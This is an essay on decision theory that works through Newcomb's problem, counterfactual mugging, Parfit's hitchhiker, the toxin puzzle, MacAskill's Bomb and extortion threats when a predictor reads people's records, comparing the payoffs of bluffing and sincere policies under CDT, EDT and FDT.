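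Comments that take little effort to write can still be informative while nobody has a reason to fake them. In the earlier invented example, 80 percent of payers and 20 percent of refusers had written "I would pay", which gave the comment a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose people learn that Omega reads comments. Refusers now have a reason to write the same thing, because before the toss a forecast of payment is worth $5,000 to them, just as it is to payers. If half of the refusers who had kept quiet now write the comment, 60 percent of refusers have it and the ratio falls to 1.33. If three-quarters of them do, the ratio is 1 and the comment no longer helps Omega tell payers from refusers. Payers then gain nothing by being payers, even if all those who wrote the comment meant it.

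Omega could respond by keeping its rule secret. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a similar problem, in which an employer rewards a worker for two tasks and only the worker knows which is easier. If he knows how each task will be rewarded, he concentrates on the easy one. Uncertainty about the rewards makes a cautious worker spread his effort, but it also exposes him to more risk. Likewise, a bluffer who doesn't know whether Omega reads comments, debts or attendance records has to fake all three. Sincere people also face more risk, because Omega may happen to check the one part of a payer's record that makes her look like a refuser.

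### Evidence that is hard to copy

Costly evidence separates payers from refusers only if it costs refusers more. Suppose Omega gives the prize to anyone who buys a certificate. At $4,000, payers and refusers both buy it, because it brings either of them $5,000 on average. At $6,000, neither does, so a high price alone doesn't separate them. A history of repaying debts that nobody could enforce may meet the condition. Repaying might cost someone who hates owing money the equivalent of $1,000, and someone who would much rather keep the money the equivalent of $6,000. Only the first person would build up such a history just to convince Omega.

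Consistency helps because a bluffer has to succeed repeatedly. If she gives herself away one time in 20, and the occasions are independent, she has about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten occasions. But the occasions may not be independent, since a good liar is likely to lie well every time.

Old evidence is also useful because someone who repaid a debt years before hearing of Omega can't have done it to impress Omega. But people change, so Omega has to weigh this advantage against the risk that the evidence is out of date.

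The same goes for acts nobody seemed likely to notice, such as returning a lost wallet found on an empty street. Their value as evidence depends on whether she thought nobody was looking. Once everyone knows that Omega can see everything, a bluffer will return wallets too, so Omega can rely only on returns made before people knew.

A public promise works differently. It is easy to make, but iCog's *How can I credibly commit to others?* points out that people who make promises put their reputations at risk. If everyone who read a woman's promise to pay would learn that she had refused, she might pay to protect her reputation. The risk would make her easier to predict, but it would also give her an ordinary reason to pay, which Nesov designed the mugging to exclude.

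### The hitchhiker's face

Sometimes the only record is an expression on someone's face. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman is stranded in the desert without water or money. A driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him on arrival, and nobody can force her to pay. AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes a version by Yudkowsky in which both people are perfectly selfish and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading facial expressions.

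Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, explains why a causal decision theorist dies in the desert. She knows that once she reaches town, she will keep her money because nothing she does there can put her back in the desert. The driver sees this in her face and leaves. The driver also leaves an evidential decision theorist, because in town she would already know that she had been rescued, and paying would tell her only that she was poorer. A follower of FDT expects to pay and can truthfully say so.

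The driver doesn't need Ekman's skill. If the hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, someone who would pay ends up with $999,000 × (1 − e) on average, and a bluffer with $1,000,000 × (1 − d). When the driver never doubts a sincere person, the sincere person again does better on average once d exceeds 0.001. Arbital also says that a driver who was only fairly good at reading faces would create much the same problem.

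Arbital's driver also asks whether the hitchhiker is trying to think one thing now, knowing that she will probably think another in the city. The question is shrewd because she might sincerely believe in the desert that she will pay, and then change her mind at the cash machine. A lie detector wouldn't catch this. Most of the students who wrongly expected to buy a daffodil presumably weren't lying either. To predict what people will do, a good forecaster has to judge whether their sincere intentions will last.

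Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, offers a reason why people have faces that give them away. A blush may embarrass someone who lies, but a person known to blush has a great advantage wherever people need to trust her. Frank, an economist, models people's tastes as solutions to problems in which they must bind themselves to do things that will later seem unattractive. Guilt, for example, can bind a hitchhiker who has promised to pay her driver $1,000. If she would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing the money, she will pay, and it helps her if this shows on her face.

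In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue that commitment of this kind can explain honesty and sincerity even between people who will never meet again. They recommend shifting attention from the prisoner's dilemma to games in which one player, like the driver, moves first and has to rely on the other.

But bluffers needn't die out. Collins writes in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's later book, that cheats thrive where everyone is honest, because nobody bothers to check, but that when nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people go to great lengths to find one another and do well together. The chance of catching a bluffer therefore depends on how many bluffers there are. Omega might keep checking anyway, but a driver who had met only honest hitchhikers might stop looking at their faces.

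### Partly transparent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on the same idea. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) explains its central distinction. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever best satisfies her preferences, so she defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argues that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser. This would be easy to defend if people were fully transparent, because constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them. Nobody thinks people are that easy to read, so Gauthier calls them *translucent*. Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*).

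How transparent must people be? Suppose that cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other player $2. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let t be the chance that a constrained maximiser trusts another, and f the chance that she mistakenly trusts a straightforward one. Average gains from a random encounter are

constrained: r × t − (1 − r) × f

straightforward: 2 × r × f

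Being constrained is better when

t / f > 1 + 1 / r

If half the population is constrained, they must trust one another more than three times as often as they trust straightforward maximisers. If only a tenth is, the ratio must exceed 11. The students in the original conversation experiment achieved a ratio of only 1.5, which is too low whatever share of the population is constrained. But the same judgement is easily good enough in Newcomb's problem, where the prize is a thousand times the sacrifice. If cooperating cost $1 and gave the other player $10, a half-constrained population would need a ratio of only 1.22, which the students exceeded. Whether the easiest way to look like a payer is to be one therefore depends on the size of the prize as well as on how well people read each other.

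The calculation allows for constrained maximisers who misjudge each other, so that one cooperates while the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds such mistakes to Gauthier's argument but finds a deeper fault. Franssen contends that the argument may work only for one person joining a population that follows simple rules, and not for rational agents who all choose their dispositions at once. That would be a serious limitation for a theory of morality, but it hardly matters with Omega, which follows a fixed rule and isn't choosing a disposition of its own.

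People's beliefs about their own transparency can matter as much as how transparent they are. *Translucent Players* (2016) models people who believe that if they intend to cooperate and then switch to defecting, others will notice with probability α. In the $1-for-$2 game, suppose the other player will cooperate unless he notices such a switch. Defecting saves $1 but risks losing $2, so cooperating is better when α exceeds one half. In Newcomb's problem, bluffing gains $1,000 but risks losing $1,000,000, so α need only exceed 0.001. Someone who thinks that Omega can see through her will therefore be sincere, even if she is wrong.

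### Keeping a disposition after it has done its work

MacIntosh raises a difficulty for Gauthier. Suppose a constrained maximiser moves second, and the other player has already cooperated because he trusted her. Her disposition has already brought her the benefit she adopted it for. The reasoning that led her to adopt it now seems to support dropping it and defecting, just as the hitchhiker seems to have every reason to keep her money once she reaches town.

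MacIntosh considers two ways she might still cooperate. Her disposition might be a permanent mechanism, such as a compulsion, which makes her cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Acquiring it was then rational, but the cooperation itself is hard to call rational or voluntary. Or she might have changed her preferences and now want to cooperate with people like herself. Cooperating is then rational in the ordinary way, but nothing is constraining her. MacIntosh favours the second reading. It fits Frank's account of guilt, and it implies that even a causal decision theorist could pay the driver if she had come to care about keeping her word. But someone who cares about that isn't facing quite the same problem, since paying now gets her something she wants.

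According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), the part of Gauthier's programme that has met with the most scepticism is the idea that rational agents would adopt a disposition that constrains their later choices, and Gauthier never specified how they could do it. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* contrasts his view with Parfit's. Gauthier holds that acting on the best disposition is itself rational. Parfit replies that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, but that the resulting acts are still irrational.

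One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* rejected this distinction, saying that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens had "better bloody well do X" when it does. Another wondered how much of this depends on the human tendency to form habits, and how much is true by definition. By definition, someone who refuses when Omega asks was never a payer, whatever she felt beforehand. That explains why Omega wouldn't reward a disposition that vanishes when she has to pay, but it doesn't show that she can acquire a more durable one just because it would make her rich.

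### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983) argues in *The Toxin Puzzle* that she can't. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you do. If you qualify, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind after you receive it.

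You would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. But you don't have to be, because by the afternoon the money will be in your account or it won't. You can foresee that you will then have no reason to drink, so you expect not to. It is hard to see how you can intend to do something you expect not to do.

The contract forbids the obvious ways to make yourself intend to drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, promising your fortune to a political party you detest, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. Remembering Newcomb's problem, you hope to find that earlier winners were the people who drank. Your nephew, a private investigator, discovers either that nobody has had the offer before or that the winners drank less often than the losers.

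Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe, so we can't form an intention or a belief merely because having it would benefit us. In his toxin puzzle, you have a reason to intend to drink the toxin, because forming that intention wins you a million dollars, but you have no reason to drink it.

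If Kavka is right, a causal decision theorist can't adopt the sincere policy in Newcomb's problem just because she sees that it would earn her more money. She can write "I would take one box", but she can't mean it. If Omega can detect bluffs, she must change what she wants or arrange a penalty for taking both boxes. Otherwise she can only bluff and hope that Omega doesn't notice.

The puzzle is less of an obstacle for people with different views about reasons. An updateless agent sees a reason to drink because drinking is part of the policy that looked best before midnight. She expects to act on that reason, so she can form the intention, and the scanner detects it. She then drinks and is ill the next day, which Kavka would regard as pointless. His argument assumes that only features of an act or its consequences can be reasons for it, and much of the disagreement between the rival decision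 theories is about that assumption. Kavka allows an exception for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. He calls them strange, but they would be easy to predict and would do very well.

### Leaving the choice to a coin

Instead of bluffing, a woman could make her choice unpredictable. Omega may learn from her record that she will decide by tossing a fair coin in front of the boxes, but not how the coin will land, so it will be right about her only half the time.

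Whether this helps her depends on what Omega does about uncertain cases. Suppose it fills the box for anyone who is more likely than not to take only that box. She could use a random device that tells her to take one box 51 percent of the time. Omega would then fill the box for certain, and on average she would get

$1,000,000 + $1,000 × 0.49 = $1,000,490

On average, she would get $490 more than someone who always took one box. In effect, she would be bluffing 49 percent of the time without hiding anything or lying. In the mugging, the same strategy would get her an average of $4,974.50 instead of $4,950.

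This advantage disappears under Nozick's rule, by which the being puts nothing in the box for people who leave the choice to chance. It also disappears if Omega fills the box with a probability equal to her chance of taking only one box.

Her coin causes a further difficulty in the mugging. She would toss it only if Omega's coin landed tails, so if Omega's coin lands heads, there may be no fact about how hers would have landed. Omega can still reward her according to her chance of paying, but if there is no such fact, it can't "compute the counterfactual truth", as Nesov has it do.

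### Computing the forecast first

A predictor can also fail because the person it is predicting works out the forecast before she chooses. If she knows her record and the rule Omega applies to it, she can do this exactly. She can then respond in four ways.

| Her response to the forecast | Forecasts that would come true | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever it is | "One box" | $1,000,000 if Omega is right |
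| Take both whatever it is | "Both" | $1,000 if Omega is right |
| Do what Omega forecast | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The last row is especially difficult because no forecast about this woman can be right, however much Omega knows about her. Even a full simulation wouldn't help. Omega can avoid this problem only by keeping her from learning its forecast, for instance by hiding its rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem between programs that read each other's code. If one is written to match the other's move and the other is written to do the opposite, they may loop forever without either making a move.

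Most people who worked out the forecast wouldn't want to do the opposite. They would want the extra $1,000, so they would be in the second row. This leads to a problem called *agent simulates predictor*, which the LessWrong user cousin_it posted in the forum's early years. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists later posts about it, including one about whether the problem is fair.

The agent in this problem has far more computing power than the predictor. She uses it as follows:

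1. She runs the predictor's whole program and sees what it has forecast.
2. She treats the forecast as settled, like any other fact she has looked up.
3. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both brings her $1,000 more, so she takes both.

The predictor is too weak to simulate her, but it can reason that she will find out its forecast, treat it as settled and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. An agent who couldn't run the predictor's program, and who took one box because she trusted its record, would get $1,000,000.

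The problem seems to come partly from her extra power, but a version with proofs shows that it also depends on what she can prove about the predictor. Suppose the agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs, as FairBot does. The agent looks for a proof that some choice brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and acts on the first proof it finds.

In one case, the predictor uses the usual axioms of arithmetic and has plenty of time, while the agent uses the stronger axioms of set theory but searches only short proofs. Set theory can prove that everything provable from those axioms of arithmetic is true. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It finds a proof that taking one box brings $1,000,000, finds no proof of a higher payoff, and takes one box. The predictor proves that the agent will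 do this and fills the box.

With their positions swapped, the predictor uses set theory but only short proofs, and the agent uses arithmetic but has time to trace the predictor's entire search. The agent can't prove in arithmetic that set theory is reliable, so it can find out what the forecast is but can't establish that it will be correct. It then proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty. It takes both either way, and the predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty.

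In each case, one program has the stronger axioms and the other has more computing time. The agent with the stronger axioms ends up rich because it can prove that the forecast will match its choice, while the agent with more time ends up poor because it learns the forecast but can't prove that the predictor is reliable. One could defend the poor agent, since taking both boxes is sensible if you have no reason to trust the predictor. That defence doesn't apply to a human who has seen the predictor succeed hundreds of times.

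An updateless agent would commit to the first row of the table, taking one box whatever her calculation shows. The predictor could foresee that as easily as it foresees greed. But she must choose this policy before she finishes simulating the predictor, because by then she will know the forecast. An agent that thinks very fast might learn the forecast by accident before she has chosen a policy.

A predictor that reads a record is the easiest kind to simulate. Unlike the predictor in cousin_it's problem, an Omega that only searches for the words "I would take one box" doesn't anticipate what she will do once she has worked out its forecast, so she can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. She loses this advantage if her record also shows how she responds to forecasts. If she had added that she would take both boxes after working out Omega's prediction, a more careful predictor would leave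 the opaque box empty.

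## Muggings, bombs and threats when the predictor reads records

A woman facing Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the opaque box holds, but in the counterfactual mugging she already knows that the coin landed tails. She will never get the $10,000, and Omega is asking her for $100. Under some decision theories, whether she should pay depends on how Omega makes its predictions.

### Whether to pay after tails

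| How Omega forecasts | CDT | EDT, once she knows it is tails | FDT or updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a conscious copy of her | Refuse, unless she may be the copy | Refuse, unless she may be the copy | Pay |
| Reasons about her decision procedure | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Reads her comments | Refuse | Refuse | Pay if the comments depend on her policy, otherwise refuse |
| Goes by her nationality | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

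CDT and EDT refuse in every row because, on tails, her payment neither causes nor indicates anything she can still benefit from, except that in the top row she may be a copy on heads, whose payment could win $10,000 for the original.

An updateless agent compares policies by their expected value before the coin toss. If Omega runs a copy of her or reasons accurately about her procedure, it will forecast refusal if her policy is to refuse, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. If Omega goes by nationality, her policy doesn't affect the forecast, so paying costs her $50 on average.

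The nationality verdict assumes that she judges a policy by what depends on it, as FDT does. She could instead judge it as evidence, from a point before she knew where she was born. A policy of paying would then be good news, because most payers are Scots. An Englishwoman who reasoned this way would pay $100 to an Omega that never rewards the English.

### One policy for the comment and the request

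When Omega reads comments, her policy consists of what she writes and what she does when asked. If Omega believes whatever it reads, her average results, calculated before the toss, are as follows.

| She writes | When asked on tails, she | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| "I would pay" | Pays | $4,950 |
| "I would pay" | Refuses | $5,000 |
| "I would refuse" | Pays | −$50 |
| "I would refuse" | Refuses | $0 |

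The best policy is to say she would pay and then refuse. An updateless agent who follows it keeps her $100 on tails without changing her plan, because she intended to refuse from the start. As in the earlier bluffing calculation, sincere paying does better if Omega catches more than one bluffer in 100 and never doubts sincere people. In that case she pays on tails, however old her comment is.

Few people choose their comments so strategically. Suppose she never expected to meet Omega and describes herself honestly online because she dislikes lying. Then only the first and last rows are open to her. An Omega that merely searches for the words "I would pay" will reward her if she would pay and not otherwise, just as a perfect simulator would, because her honesty makes the forecast depend on her policy. Even if she isn't perfectly honest, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the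 probability that she wrote the comment by more than one percentage point.

Someone who has never written about such problems has left no comments that could depend on her policy. If Omega treats that silence as a sign that she would refuse, she should refuse.

### If Omega may come back

Nesov stipulates that Omega will never return. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* dropped this condition and considered someone who has never thought about the problem until Omega asks for the money. Becoming a payer costs her $100 now and is worth $4,950 in any later game, so becoming one is worthwhile only if the chance of another game is above about 2 percent. LessWrong's entry on the problem, also called *Counterfactual Mugging*, says that CDT also seems to recommend paying when the game recurs.

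Suppose Omega reads records and forecasts that a causal decision theorist will do whatever she did the last time it asked her to pay. Suppose she also knows how many games there will be. Paying now gets her a favourable forecast in the next game, which is worth $5,000 on average, so she pays whenever Omega asks before the final game. If it asks in the final game, she refuses, even though it forecast that she would pay.

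The causal decision theorist can make thousands of dollars from an Omega that reads her record, but nothing from one that reasons about her. The second Omega can work out that she will refuse to pay in the final game, whatever she has done before. Paying in the game before that can't improve the final forecast, so she refuses there too. As a participant in the thread noticed, the same argument applies to every earlier game.

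### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

According to LessWrong's entry, Chris Leong and cousin_it independently proposed a variant in which Omega asks the person for $100 whichever way the coin lands. Omega then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Her policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 |
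| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse either way | $0 | $0 |

People who refuse to pay in the mugging often say that once they know the coin landed tails, what would have happened on heads is irrelevant. Someone who applied this rule here would look at the coin, treat her behaviour on the other side as fixed, and refuse to pay, saving $100. She would do this whichever side came up, so she would always leave with nothing. Someone who pays ends up $9,900 richer than her in the actual world. The entry describes the case as an argument for considering what one would have done in other circumstances.

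It supports paying in the original mugging less than it seems to. How the coin lands is a trivial difference, like wall colour in two otherwise identical rooms, so a woman who pays after heads would very probably have paid after tails. Her payment is evidence that she is about to receive money, and an evidential decision theorist can pay for that reason alone. In the original mugging, only a version of her who got heads would benefit. LessWrong's entry calls the mugging a "mixed-upside" case, in contrast with "all-upside" cases, where updateless choice improves the agent's actual situation.

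One proposed fix raises the price to $200 for one outcome of the coin toss, so that her choices under the two outcomes no longer automatically match. This weakens the purely selfish reason for paying, but it also makes it less certain that someone who pays under one outcome would pay under the other.

An Omega that only reads comments can give a payer her $9,900. If she has written "I would pay", it predicts that she would pay whichever way the coin falls. But a refuser who has written the same comment gets $10,000 either way. The argument for paying depends on payers getting $9,900 and refusers getting nothing, which requires Omega's forecast to vary with a person's policy.

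Across a population, payers average $10,000 × t − $100 and refusers average $10,000 × f, where t is the predictor's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. The invented comment-reader has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, so payers average $7,900 and refusers $2,000. A woman who knows both her comment and Omega's rule is still $100 better off refusing. Here, unlike in the mugging, that knowledge changes what an evidential decision theorist does after seeing the coin. She pays if she is unsure of her record and refuses if she knows it.

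### No-mega

Paying Omega is a good policy only if she is more likely to meet someone who rewards it than someone who punishes it. A reader of Nesov's post invented *No-mega*, who predicts whether she would have paid in the mugging and gives her $10,000 only if she would have refused. No-mega offers her no choice. The reader imagined a magic box that releases No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. If both predict perfectly, a payer averages $4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser averages $10,000 × p, so paying is better if p is below about 0.33.

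If both read records, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the payer's advantage is

(t − f) × ($5,000 − $15,000 × p) − $50 × (1 − p)

The cut-off for p remains about 0.33 with the comment-reader's discrimination of 60 points, but falls to 0.30 with the seven points that language models achieved from interviews and to 0.20 with two points. Even a poor predictor therefore changes the comparison little, until its discrimination approaches the one point needed to make paying worthwhile.

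Yudkowsky replied that it matters whether No-mega predicts what he would do if he knew about No-mega or if he didn't. Old comments may be evidence for only one of these predictions. If someone wrote "I would pay" before hearing of No-mega, the comment is weak evidence of how they would respond after hearing of it.

Another participant objected that once Omega has appeared, it is almost certain that Omega exists and No-mega doesn't. An updateless agent can't rely on this, because she is supposed to judge policies by the beliefs she held before Omega appeared. Someone else suggested adding a reversed No-mega, who rewards payers and is about as likely as the original, so that the two cancel out.

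That is a reasonable way to treat beings we have no evidence about, but we have some evidence from ordinary life about their human counterparts. One reader pointed out that we value friends who would give us $1,000 in an emergency because they believe we would do the same for them. Far more people seem to reward those they judge to be generous than to punish them for it.

LessWrong's entry also describes a version in which the 10,000th digit of π replaces the coin. An updateless agent must then judge her policy as if she didn't know the digit. This is natural enough for a digit she has never calculated, but much less so for the first digit, because she would be paying for what Omega would have done if π had not begun with 3. The theory alone doesn't specify what state of knowledge she should judge her policy from.

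### Bomb

In MacAskill's *Bomb*, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, following a policy leads to a painful death instead of the loss of $100. A woman must take one of two open boxes. Right costs her $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the woman and put the bomb in Left if and only if the predictor forecast that the woman would take Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she forecast Right and that the bomb is in Left. The woman is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation.

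CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if her procedure output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too and there would be no bomb. He thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect: someone who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

As a policy chosen in advance, taking Left kills her once in a trillion trillion cases, while taking Right always costs $100. Left is better unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

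Now take away the simulation and let the predictor work from the woman's old letters. Let e be the chance that the predictor wrongly expects Right from someone who would take Left. The policy of taking Left is better only if

e × (value of her life) < $100

If she values her life at $1,000,000, as the stranded hitchhiker did, e must be below one in 10,000 for taking Left to be the better policy. If the predictor were wrong about 20 percent of such people, that policy would cost $200,000 on average, so an updateless agent would take Right without any appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs. Only an almost infallible predictor could justify taking Left in Bomb, because the possible loss is much larger than the $100 she might save. A small edge is enough in Newcomb's problem, where the possible gain far outweighs the sacrifice.

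A long run of correct forecasts wouldn't show that the predictor was that good. She could get a perfect score by tossing a coin and leaving truthful notes. On heads, she writes that she forecast Left and planted no bomb, so the reader takes Left for free. On tails, she writes that she forecast Right and planted the bomb, so the reader takes Right and pays. Everyone who wants to stay alive and save money makes the forecast come true, although the predictor knows nothing about anyone. Her score would suffer only if she met people who would take Left despite the bomb, and an updateless agent needs to know what happens to those people.

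### How critics and defenders would judge the bomb without a simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, defends taking Left but denies that the woman does so knowing she will burn. She can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and if the simulation takes Left, nobody is hurt and the real woman saves $100. The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical white rooms and must decide whether to open a box, which contains $10,000 in one room and a $100 fine in the other. The post argues that it is a mistake to ask what that person should do in the room with the fine, because they can't tell which room they are in.

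This defence fails if the predictor only read letters, because the woman then knows that she is real and that the note is about a real bomb. A commenter under the post made a similar change, replacing the simulation with a careful analysis of the woman's brain. The commenter thought that she would obviously do better to take Right, but that FDT would still recommend Left.

Another participant answered that FDT's recommendation depends on what notes the predictor might leave. The predictor might leave no note, a note reporting a forecast of Left, or a note reporting a forecast of Right. With two choices in each case, there are eight possible policies, and MacAskill compares only two. The participant argued that for almost any plausible assumption about when notes appear and whether they are true, the best policy takes Right on reading that the bomb is in Left. The note is also easier to explain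 if the predictor reads records, because a predictor who reads the woman's letters can forecast her choice first and then write the note, while one who simulates her has to decide whether to show the simulated woman a note before knowing what it should say.

As with an old comment about Omega, the forecast could depend on the woman's present answer if she had once worked through this same case, honestly reported her conclusion and learned nothing relevant since. But she would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure that all three conditions held to justify taking Left.

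MacAskill's principle gives the same verdict whether the predictor uses letters or a simulation, since the woman knows where the bomb is either way. The critic who revived the dispute in 2026 also rejects taking Left. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, he says that FDT recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes if the predictor looks only at a correlated trait, such as whether the person had a professor who two-boxed. On that reading, FDT should recommend Right when the predictor relies on letters, so critics and defenders agree about what to do. He would still object to FDT's reason, because he thinks it absurd that two perfectly correlated methods of prediction could call for different choices.

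Another of his examples is harder for defenders to answer. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those it predicts will cut off a leg 30 years later for no benefit. The critic thinks it would be crazy to do so once awake. Let waking be worth W and losing the leg cost L, and suppose the predictor wakes a fraction t of the people who would cut off a leg and a fraction f of those who wouldn't. The first group averages t × (W − L) and the second f × W. If losing the leg would cancel half the value of waking, the first policy is better once t is more than twice f. A record-reader with rates of 80 and 20 percent easily meets that condition. So, unlike in Bomb, an updateless agent would have to cut off her leg even if the predictor's accuracy were quite ordinary, provided that its records varied with her policy.

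### Threats against people who pay

Being known as someone who would pay Omega also has a cost. A reader of Nesov's post warned that a payer loses money if she is likely to mistake a con man for Omega. A genuine game is worth $4,950 to her and a con man costs her $100, so she loses money overall if she meets more than 49 con men for every genuine game. Nobody has reported a genuine game, and con men can also search for people who have written that they would pay.

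Extortionists have the strongest reason to look for people who pay. The 2026 critic imagines a reliable predictor who blackmails only people who would pay $100. He accepts that it is better to be someone who wouldn't pay, but says that once the threat has arrived, the rational choice is to pay and avoid ruin. Schwarz makes the same point with a demand for $1. A follower of FDT refuses, because a policy of refusing would have kept the blackmailer away.

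That reasoning assumes that the blackmailer seldom threatens the wrong people. Let t now be the share of payers he threatens and f the share of refusers. If he always carries out his threats, and doing so costs the victim H, payers lose $100 × t on average and refusers lose H × f. Refusing is the better policy when

t / f > H / $100

If an extortionist demands $100 and threatens $10,000 of harm, refusing is the better policy only if he is more than 100 times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser. If he threatens 80 percent of payers and 20 percent of refusers, payers lose $80 on average and refusers lose $2,000, so even an updateless agent should be someone who pays. An extortionist who picked victims as well as Sergeant Finley forecast tornadoes would be about 21 times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser, so refusing would be better only for harms below about $2,100.

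She could bluff by announcing that she never gives in to threats, while planning to pay if one arrives. She loses $100 if the extortionist sees through the bluff, but $10,000 if she is sincere and he wrongly doubts her. Sincerity is therefore better only if he sees through bluffers more than 100 times as often as he doubts sincere people.

When his records consist of past payments, every decision theory gives her some reason to refuse. If paying once would put her on a list and bring five more demands for $100, giving in each time would cost her a total of $600. A causal decision theorist would refuse the first demand if the threatened harm was below $600 and a refusal would keep her off the list. The theories disagree when the threat is secret or certain to be the last, because refusing then prevents no future demands.

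Whether a woman's record of refusing threats protects her also depends on how many other people refuse. Suppose a successful threat earns an extortionist $100 and a failed one costs him $400 in wasted effort and risk of arrest. He should threaten only people who are more than 80 percent likely to pay. If 95 percent of the population pays, a woman whose record is four times as common among refusers than among payers is still about 83 percent likely to pay, so he will threaten her despite her record.

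### The predictor as another player

Macé argues that one can treat a problem with a perfect predictor as a game between two players, in which the predictor observes the other player's action and makes its best response. Game theorists call the player who commits first the *Stackelberg leader* and the one who responds the *follower*. The woman leads by being someone who refuses threats, and the extortionist responds by leaving her alone.

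A predictor who reads records is a follower who sees the leader's move only indirectly. If the record varies with her policy, she can still lead, though errors weaken her influence. If he predicts from her nationality instead, she can't lead, because he will make the same move whatever her policy is. She should then take his move as given and choose her best reply.

One defender of FDT applies this idea to Bomb by comparing the predictor to a criminal who holds companies' data to ransom. The criminal attacks only companies he expects to pay, because a failed attack costs him money. A company that never pays will avoid most attacks but occasionally suffer a serious loss when he misjudges it. On this view, the woman who takes Left is suffering the rare bad outcome of a generally successful policy.

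The criminal loses money on a failed attack, whereas the long-dead predictor in MacAskill's story has nothing to gain or lose. One can always invent preferences that make her rule a best response, but they don't make her better at telling people apart. A criminal who wastes money on people who refuse has a reason to look for better records and learn which boasts to ignore.

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, presents one response to the theory. On this view, people go wrong because they fail to formalise situations that contain good predictors, not because their decision theories are faulty, and game theorists would probably get the right answers once someone had specified the problems fully. For a predictor that reads records, a full specification would have to include what the record contains, when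 it became fixed and whether a different policy would have changed it. But it wouldn't settle whether the woman, once threatened, should act on the policy that was best beforehand.

### Judging the policy or the act

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear whether FDT evaluates acts, agents or ways of deciding. He draws a comparison with moral theories that judge a set of rules by its consequences, but an act by whether it follows the best rules. On such a theory, the right act need not have the best consequences. FDT could judge acts in this indirect way, but MacAskill thinks its defenders could then no longer claim without qualification that it gets people the most of what they want.

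Like Parfit, the 2026 critic distinguishes useful dispositions from rational acts. The 2025 defence of FDT rejects the distinction, arguing that a one-boxer is just someone who takes one box. Yudkowsky argued in the original thread that an agent who would refuse to pay Omega, but could rewrite its own decision procedure, would rewrite it to pay. He saw little point in studying a theory that its own followers would abandon.

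That argument is strongest for an agent who can still change her policy before the prediction, and weaker for the woman reading the note, because nothing she changes now can remove the bomb. Defenders reply that an agent in Newcomb's problem can't change what is in the box either. But that agent can still hope the box is full, whereas the woman has been told that the bomb is in Left.

The two sides also measure success in different groups. Critics consider people who have read that the bomb is in Left, because the person choosing knows she is one of them. In this group, those who take Right pay $100 and live, and those who take Left die. Defenders consider everyone who might have faced MacAskill's predictor, because a person's policy helps determine whether she ends up reading that the bomb is in Left. In this larger group, those with a policy of taking Left almost always face no bomb and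 save $100.

If the predictor goes by nationality, her policy doesn't affect this, so defenders lose their reason for preferring the second comparison. Taking Right is then both the best policy and the best act, just as refusing the mugger is both. The best policy and the best act are also the same when a trusting Omega reads comments that she can choose strategically, because the best policy is to write "I would pay" and then refuse. They differ for the woman who can't bring herself to lie online. If the coin lands tails, her honest comment has won her nothing, and she must decide whether having had an even chance of $10,000 is a reason to pay $100 now.
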